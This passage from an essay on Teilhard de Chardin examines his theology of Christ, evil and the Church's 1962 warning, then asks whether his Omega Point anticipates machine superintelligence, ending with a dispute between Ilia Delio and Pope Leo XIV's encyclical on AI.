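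In *Christ the Evolver*, written in Peking in 1942, Teilhard applied the idea to redemption. Theologians had usually explained the cross as making amends for sin. He kept that meaning but wanted to add another, in which Christ carries the weight of a world that advances only through labour and pain.

Teilhard asks in *The Christic* whether the fit between a universe that needs a centre and a Christ who needs a universe could be mere coincidence. Biologists have not found independently that the universe converges, which would have made this fit impressive. Teilhard himself had doubts, because he could name no other writer who shared his vision and it had not made him a better man. He wondered whether he was "the dupe of a mirage". He reassured himself that the vision was coherent, that others were beginning to feel it, and that it made both God and the world greater than he had been taught.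 The last reason is a hope that the universe is as good as we could wish.

### The return of Christ

The first Christians expected Christ to return soon. Teilhard placed the end far in the future and explained the delay by arguing that the parousia, Christ's return, requires humanity to mature collectively first. *The Heart of the Problem* (1949) compares it with the first Christmas, which Christians had long agreed could happen only once the world was socially and politically ready. In the same way, Christ would return only once humanity had reached a critical point of unity.

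On this view, maturity is necessary for Christ's return but does not bring it about by itself. Gray explains that people assemble the "raw materials" and God performs the final act. People can therefore hasten the end by their work, and Gray thinks Teilhard meant building a human community more than mastering nature through technology. This gives Christians a religious reason to care about research and politics, which many had treated as a way of passing the time until heaven.

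If Christ's return depends on humanity's success, a nuclear war could prevent it. Teilhard avoids this problem by holding that God guarantees the outcome, but then God himself makes sure we meet the condition. The view also fits poorly with the gospels, where Christ comes like a thief in the night and nobody can predict the date from the state of the world.

### The charge of pantheism

Readers understandably suspected Teilhard of pantheism, the belief that God and the universe are the same thing. In *The Heart of Matter*, he recalls that as a small boy he secretly worshipped an "Iron God", at one time the lock-pin of a plough, because nothing seemed more solid. He recalls despairing when he found that iron rusts. In 1919 he wrote a hymn to matter in which he blessed it as "the flesh of Christ".

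Teilhard answers the charge of pantheism on pages 309 and 310 of *The Phenomenon of Man* by recalling that the centre exists before the universe it gathers, so God cannot be the product of a merger. He accepts the word "pantheism" for the final state only in the sense that God will be "all in everyone", through a love that keeps persons distinct. *The Christic* describes two kinds of mysticism, in which people have tried to reach God by escaping from the world or by dissolving into it, and proposes a third, in which they move with the world towards its centre.

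This is a good answer, because someone who believes in a transcendent God and in distinct persons who love him is not a pantheist, even if he writes warmly about matter. *Teilhard de Chardin's Ideas Find Resonance Inside the Vatican*, in the National Catholic Register, reports that the German Catholic philosopher Dietrich von Hildebrand was still troubled because he thought Teilhard subordinated the individual soul to cosmic processes. That complaint is different from the charge of pantheism, and fairer, since Teilhard gives much more space to the species than to any one person's life with God.

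### The freedom of grace

In Catholic teaching, grace is God's free gift of a share in his own life, and human nature can neither earn it nor require it. But if evolution cannot succeed without Omega, and Omega is Christ, then God seems obliged to become incarnate.

In the footnote on page 298, Teilhard replies that nature needs a centre and that God gives far more than that. He could have added that God was free not to create a world of this kind at all. The reply supports the claim that the intimacy God offers is a free gift. It gives less support to the same claim about the Incarnation, because on page 294 God unifies the world by entering it. To keep the Incarnation a free gift, Teilhard would have to say that God could have unified the world in some other way.

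He also made Christ depend on evolution. In *The Christic* he says that Christ saves evolution, then asks whether we should add that evolution saves Christ. According to an editorial note in *The Heart of Matter*, Church censors objected when he described the universe as a completion of God. He agreed to write "satisfaction" instead, but later told his friends that the universe was much more to God than a satisfying product. Ephesians supports him if he meant that Christ's body grows as people join it, but the censors had good reason to object if he meant that God himself lacked something.

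### Sin and evil

*The Phenomenon of Man* barely discusses evil before a three-page appendix (pp. 311–313), which Teilhard wrote in Rome in October 1948. He explains that he had left evil out because it was obvious. He lists four kinds: failure, which is common wherever things advance by trial and error; decay and death, which make room for new life; the loneliness and anxiety of a thinking creature in a universe it does not understand; and the effort that all growth requires. These evils arise "through the very structure of the system". He leaves theologians to decide whether the world also contains an excess of evil that only "some catastrophe or primordial deviation" could explain.

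He had reason to be careful. His essay on original sin had ended his teaching, and his superiors had also made him subscribe to six propositions. Kemp (2019) finds that earlier historians misunderstood the role of the Holy Office, the Vatican's department for doctrine, in that case, but were right that the Office was concerned about human origins.

R. C. Zaehner, a British scholar of religion, wrote that Teilhard's insistence on human convergence "makes a mockery of human suffering". Gray, who quotes him, replies that Teilhard had experienced evil in the trenches and probably offered hope deliberately, fearing that pessimism would be self-fulfilling. Gray also suspects that a lasting anxiety about meaninglessness underlay Teilhard's whole system, but concedes that Zaehner may be right that Teilhard had a blind spot.

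The appendix explains why a world that develops by trial and error contains failure and pain, but it explains wickedness much less well. Large numbers may make it certain that somebody will commit murder, but this does not explain why the murderer is to blame, and blame distinguishes a sin from an accident. Elsewhere Teilhard gives a better account, in which sin is disunion, a refusal to join with others. The Jesuit theologian Henri de Lubac, his friend and chief defender, pointed out that this revives an old Christian theme. The account still has difficulty with crimes that required close co-operation among the people who committed them, as some of the worst in Teilhard's lifetime did.

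His optimism affected his practical judgement too. On page 282 he calls for "a nobly human form of eugenics" to replace natural selection. When he wrote this, the German state had been forcibly sterilising people for several years.

### The 1962 warning and the popes

The Holy Office's *Monitum on the Writings of Fr. Teilhard de Chardin, SJ* (1962), dated 30 June, makes no judgement on the science but states that the works contain "such ambiguities and indeed even serious errors, as to offend Catholic doctrine". The Holy Office asked bishops, religious superiors and the heads of seminaries and universities to protect people's minds, especially those of the young. It did not ban the books. *Inquiry or inquisition* (2018), in the Jesuit magazine *America*, points out that the warning did not name any error, so his defenders had no particular charge to answer. The magazine also mentions a theory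 that the warning was a political move to weaken his influence on the Second Vatican Council, which opened that October.

The Holy Office had been watching Teilhard for decades. *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Elusive Target of the Holy Office (1931-50)* (2024), an archival study that describes him as "always accused, never condemned", dates its first file on him to 1931.

De Lubac published his long defence, *The Religion of Teilhard de Chardin*, in the same year as the warning. He had been under suspicion himself, and his superiors had removed him from teaching in 1950. Gray sets out the rules that de Lubac and later defenders established for reading Teilhard. Critics should read all of Teilhard before judging any passage, treat his thought as a whole, and give more weight to his considered works than to occasional essays. They should also compare him with the whole Catholic tradition, including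 the Bible and the early Church Fathers, not only with recent textbooks. Read this way, Teilhard appears as a loyal Catholic with gaps in his theology, whose novelty comes from his view of evolution.

These rules are fair to Teilhard as a man. But a defender can use them to excuse almost any sentence, and the Holy Office was worried about students who would read only one of his books. He may have had sound faith and still written ambiguously.

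Later popes have praised Teilhard without withdrawing the warning. In a 1981 letter, Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, John Paul II's secretary of state, called him "a man possessed by Christ in the depths of his soul", as the Catholic Herald reports. When newspapers took this for a change of policy, the Vatican's press office denied it and said the newspapers had ignored the letter's reservations.

Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI, credited Teilhard in *Introduction to Christianity* (1968) with making Paul's cosmic Christ accessible again, although he had reservations about the biological language. La Civiltà Cattolica's *Joseph Ratzinger lettore di Teilhard de Chardin* adds that Ratzinger detected some influence from Teilhard in *Gaudium et spes*, the Second Vatican Council's document on the Church in the modern world. As pope, in 2009, he spoke of Teilhard's "great vision" of the cosmos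 as a living host (the consecrated bread of the Mass).

Pope Francis cited Teilhard in a footnote to his encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015), and in Mongolia in 2023 he called him "often misunderstood". In February 2025, in a message from his hospital in Rome to the Pontifical Academy for Life, Francis (2025) described him as "daring and inspiring". These popes praised Teilhard's cosmic vision but did not endorse his account of evil or his claim that evolution points to Christ.

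Members of the Pontifical Council for Culture asked Francis in 2017 to lift the warning, the National Catholic Register reports, but he did not. His successor, Leo XIV, has announced no change, so the warning appears to still stand in December 2026. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, Delio (2026) criticises Leo's encyclical from Teilhard's point of view.

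## Is the Omega Point a forecast of superintelligence?

Teilhard forecast a networked humanity that would think better with the help of its machines, but he did not predict that a machine would surpass human thought. A superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the best human minds, could be a single machine or a network of people and machines. Neither would be the Omega Point, which he believed already existed.

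### What he wrote about machines

Teilhard de Chardin's January 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere* describes machines as organs that humanity has grown outside the body. Other animals turned their limbs into tools, such as wings or digging paws, and could not turn them back. Humans kept versatile hands and made their tools separately. Each invention soon spreads to everyone, and each new machine depends on existing ones, so all the machines on Earth tend to become "a single, vast, organized mechanism".

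Teilhard says that radio and television already link people in a kind of shared consciousness and may be forerunners of telepathy. Electronic computers, he says, spare people tedious work and, by speeding up thought, are leading to a revolution in research. He concludes that all these devices are signs of "a particular kind of super-Brain".

The collective brain Teilhard describes is made of people, though out of context it sounds like a prediction of superintelligent machines. He calls it "a Brain of brains" and notes that, unlike nerve cells, each of its units can think for itself. A few lines later he grants that "no distinct center of superhuman consciousness has yet appeared on earth". For his own time, he claims only that minds working together can reach ideas that nobody could have reached alone. He also calls the noosphere "a stupendous thinking machine", but the phrase ends a passage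 about teams of human researchers.

The same essay is optimistic about unemployment. Machines had put tens of millions of people out of work, and Teilhard thought economists were wrong to be horrified. He argues that machinery frees people to think, just as we can reason only because our digestion runs by itself. He calls putting the unemployed back into the industrial machine "a biological absurdity" and says their energy should go into research. This would have been little comfort to someone who had just lost a job, and it assumes that people will still do the research. Teilhard saw computers as aids to the researcher, and he did not ask what people would do if computers could do the research too.

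### Changing heredity and the brain

On pages 249 and 250 of *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin expects biologists to control heredity through genes and to influence the growth of the brain through hormones. He thinks that once chemists can make proteins, they may produce a new wave of living things. He writes that "thought might artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself" and that life might then "rebound forward". This is close to the modern idea of an intelligence that improves itself, since a better brain could find further ways to improve brains.

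However, Teilhard considers such improvement secondary. He immediately adds that however well science remodels individual human beings, it will still have to unite them. On page 278 he suspects that the individual brain may have reached its organic limits, and says that evolution is now joining minds together. For him, even a genius with an engineered brain would still need to be united with other people.

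### Computation in place of consciousness

In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, the philosopher Steinhart (2008) presents Teilhard as a forerunner of transhumanism, the movement to take people beyond their biological limits through technology. He compares Teilhard with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who divides the universe's history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with biology, and the universe "waking up". Kurzweil's Singularity is a period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Teilhard's sequence of atoms, cells, brains and a worldwide network of machines closely matches the first four epochs. The later epochs match less closely, and Steinhart himself places Teilhard's singularity after Kurzweil's, at the parousia (the Second Coming of Christ).

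Steinhart also calls Teilhard "almost certainly the first" to discuss technology accelerating until human intelligence becomes superintelligence. This is doubtful, because the physicist J. D. Bernal had already imagined human brains kept alive in machines, wired together into compound minds and spreading through space, in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929).

One of Steinhart's quotations also suggests more than Teilhard meant. Steinhart writes that the machines "begin to operate on themselves", and cites a sentence in which Teilhard says they accelerate "their own growth". But in the next sentence Teilhard says that the inventive core of the whole apparatus is the thinking centre of the noosphere, which at that time could only mean people. Teilhard therefore doesn't describe the central idea of most singularity forecasts, a machine that designs better machines without us.

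Steinhart thinks Teilhard was wrong to credit atoms and cells with consciousness, so he replaces "consciousness" with "computation" throughout. The law of complexity-consciousness becomes a law that more complex systems and more powerful computers emerge together. To measure complexity, he borrows the physicist Charles Bennett's idea of logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer would need to produce a thing from its shortest description. This is better than counting atoms because it ranks a living body above a heap of sand, as Teilhard wanted. The heap needs a long description, because its grains lie at random, but a computer could print out the arrangement quickly. A living body is deep because it took a very long evolution to produce.

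Steinhart's definition of power works less well. He counts one computer as more powerful than another if the first can simulate the second but not vice versa. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough memory and time, so an old laptop with enough memory would count as equally powerful as the fastest supercomputer. The definition ignores speed, which might be one of the main differences between a superintelligence and us, and which Teilhard thought people had neglected.

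Replacing consciousness with computation also removes Teilhard's argument for a personal Omega. A pocket calculator computes, but hardly anyone thinks it has an inner life. If evolution leads towards greater computation, its end point would be an extremely powerful computer, and we could not infer that this computer was a person or could love anyone.

Steinhart's reading also changes what survives death. He identifies the soul with a program that runs on the body and could run on something else. But Teilhard held that nobody can hand on what matters most in a person, and a program can be handed on as often as we like. If somebody ran two copies, it would be hard to say which was the person who had died.

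To explain how mind could leave matter, Steinhart supposes that the deepest level of the physical world is a network of infinitely powerful computers, on which our descendants might learn to run. There is no evidence of such a network. He concedes that any theory of an Omega Point is difficult to defend, and says he assumes Teilhard's version to see where it leads.

### The global brain

*Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere* (Vidal, 2021) stays closer to the 1947 essay, commenting on it passage by passage. Vidal, a philosopher in Brussels, nearly equates the noosphere with the "global brain", the idea that people and their computers, connected by the internet, form a single system for processing information. On this reading, people still do some of the thinking, and no theology is required. Teilhard's contemporary Vladimir Vernadsky, a Russian geochemist, also had a secular version of the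 noosphere.

Some readers credit Teilhard with predicting the internet. Vidal thinks Teilhard came very close, because he mentions communication networks and computers in the same paragraph, but notes that he never explicitly connected them. Teilhard also underestimated computers, whose effects have gone far beyond research.

Vidal finds the comparison with a brain useful but insufficient. Two systems may both have billions of parts but little else in common, and having many parts does not guarantee that the parts interact in the right way. Any real resemblance may be partly deliberate, because Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, wanted computers to link information as freely as the brain does.

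It is harder to say whether the global brain could have a self. Vidal suggests that a system that was both highly integrated and highly differentiated might become conscious, as brains do. In one theory he mentions, consciousness arises in a "global workspace" that makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. He asks what would play that role in the noosphere. There is no obvious candidate, since the internet carries billions of separate conversations and most of the people in them never hear of one another. Even if a planetary self did appear, it would depend on cables and power stations, so Teilhard would still have to look beyond it for a centre that could not perish.

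### Omega, a machine and a network

| | Omega | Machine superintelligence | Networked collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes more intelligent | Humanity as a whole | A computer system | People and machines together |
| Built or already there | The united state develops, but the centre already exists | Built | Built piece by piece, mostly without a plan |
| What unites it | Love | Capability and design | Communication and usefulness |
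| Individual persons | Survive and become more distinct | Might be helped, ignored or replaced | Stay separate but depend more on one another |
| Where mind goes | Out of matter | Possibly through space, always in hardware | Stays in brains and machines |
| Timescale | Hundreds of thousands of years or more | Often decades or less | Already under way |

The network fits the early part of Teilhard's picture well, because it makes people collectively more capable and leaves them distinct. But it does not unite them very deeply. Two scientists can share data for years and still dislike each other. Teilhard expected a deeper union. He wrote in 1947 that humanity was building its brain and might tomorrow find its heart, when sympathy spread through the whole human mass. He admitted that this seemed fantastic in a world full of hatred, and answered that changes which look impossible become easy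 at a different scale. That is sometimes true in physics, but the growth of the network since then gives little sign that it is true of human affairs.

A conscious machine that knew and cared for every person on Earth would come closer than any collective to the present and lovable centre that Teilhard thought people needed. But a machine's intelligence alone would not show that it was conscious or cared about anyone. Even a conscious, caring machine would fail Teilhard's other requirements. It would depend on its hardware and could break down, and because it does not yet exist, it could not have been drawing molecules into cells three billion years ago, as he thought Omega was.

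Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread from the Earth and reorganise "dumb" matter until the universe is full of thought, whereas Teilhard expected thought to stop needing matter. Teilhard's main reason for setting aside the settlement of space was that human bodies suit only the Earth. That reason does not apply to machines, but in his 1947 essay consciousness finally breaks "through the material framework of Time and Space", which neither a computer nor a network could do.

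Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, while Teilhard allowed up to millions of years for reaching the Omega Point. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (pp. 276–277), he calls the human species almost newborn compared with earlier layers of animal life, which lasted about eighty million years on average. He did think a globally organised world was close. A superintelligent machine built this century could therefore be an early stage in the process he described, but hardly its end.

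### Danger from machines

Teilhard feared that people would become like machines. He had seen totalitarian states treat them as parts, and in a 1947 essay he warned that people who merely mesh like gear-wheels become mechanical themselves. But he ended the essay by telling readers that they "may be reassured", because the industrial system did not threaten to crush them or take their souls. The English translation refers to the "insidious growth" of computers, but the passage is admiring, so he probably meant only that few people had noticed the growth.

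He does not discuss a machine with aims of its own in either work, although the idea already existed. The English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines were evolving and would one day be our masters. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers exterminate humanity.

Machines are also missing from the disasters that Teilhard de Chardin considers on pages 274 to 276 of *The Phenomenon of Man*. He mentions comets, earthquakes, microbes, sterility, war and revolution. He says all of them are possible in theory, but "we have higher reasons for being sure that they will *not* happen". His reasons, as elsewhere, are that thought has arisen only once and that its failure would be absurd.

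His defence of the first reason shows how poorly the argument applies to machines. The palaeontologist W. D. Matthew had suggested that if humanity died out, another thinking species would soon replace it. Teilhard replied that Matthew could not say where on the tree of life the new branch would grow. A thinking machine would not need to grow from any branch, because people would build it. And if thought must survive in the universe, it could survive in machines after the last human being had died. Teilhard would have objected that human persons are irreplaceable, but this is a claim about their value, which does not guarantee their survival. His confidence is unfounded, and it is dangerous if it persuades people that they need not take precautions.

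### A physical Omega

The American physicist Frank Tipler tried to turn Omega into a theory of physics, first with the cosmologist John Barrow in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) and then alone. In the version that Steinhart describes, life spreads from the Earth until it occupies half the universe. Around that time the universe stops expanding and begins to collapse. The collapse supplies energy that life uses to compute faster and faster, without limit. At the last moment the universe is an infinitely powerful computer, which is Tipler's Omega Point. Tipler thinks the computers of the far future will resurrect everyone who has ever died by simulating them.

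Tipler's theory depends on the universe eventually collapsing. In a universe that expands forever, usable energy spreads ever more thinly, and if the expansion accelerates, distant regions move permanently out of reach, so no computer could use the whole universe. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, which meant the expansion was accelerating. Steinhart concludes that the evidence appears to refute Tipler. The acceleration could in principle reverse, and Tipler later argued that future life might reverse it by annihilating matter, but nobody knows whether that is possible. Tipler deserves some credit for proposing a theory that astronomers could test, which Teilhard seldom did.

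### The dispute over *Magnifica Humanitas*

According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed his encyclical on artificial intelligence on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour. He writes that our duty in the age of AI is "to remain profoundly human". He contrasts the tower of Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem, and says that people come to love and become open to God through their limits. He rejects the idea that a hybrid of human and machine would be "a new evolutionary stage", and worries that people who seek companionship from AI may stop wanting it from other people.

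Ilia Delio, an American Franciscan sister and theologian, shares many of these concerns, but in her National Catholic Reporter column she objects to the word "remain". She thinks it treats human nature as finished, whereas Teilhard saw humanity as still developing. If relationships make us persons, as Leo says, she sees no reason why a vast new web of relations through machines should threaten personhood. It could be the next medium in which persons develop. In a longer version for the Center for Christogenesis, *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, she distinguishes the Omega Point from a technological singularity because minds converge on the Omega Point through love.

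Delio also argues that Leo places God too far outside us. She suggests that people who have learned to look for God only at a distance find nothing sacred within themselves and project the sacred onto a machine. She therefore wants to deepen people's inner lives, whereas Leo relies on governance and protection. Her account may explain some people's devotion to chatbots, but loneliness is a simpler explanation, and it would apply equally to people who were never taught about God.

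Delio is right that Teilhard thought humanity unfinished. But an unfinished creature can develop badly, and a defender of Leo could reply that "remain" is sensible advice until we know which changes are improvements. She points out that we are what an earlier form became when it surpassed itself, but that earlier form no longer exists. Leo may also see human nature as less fixed than she suggests. William Eidle, a reader who admired her essay, commented on the Center for Christogenesis website that parts of the encyclical almost anticipate Teilhard, and quoted Leo's statement that we are called in Christ "to cooperate in the work of creation".

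She also exaggerates the difference between their remedies. Teilhard de Chardin wanted governance as well as love, and on page 283 of *The Phenomenon of Man* he calls for planning on a world scale, including the distribution of resources and the best use of the powers that mechanisation has released.

Teilhard's principles support Leo's view of AI companions. Two lonely people who meet through a machine may achieve the union "centre to centre" that Teilhard wanted, but someone who confides in a program with no inner life has nobody to unite with. Delio agrees that no machine can counterfeit genuine community. Her hope for a web of machine relations therefore depends on whether the machines bring people together or replace them.
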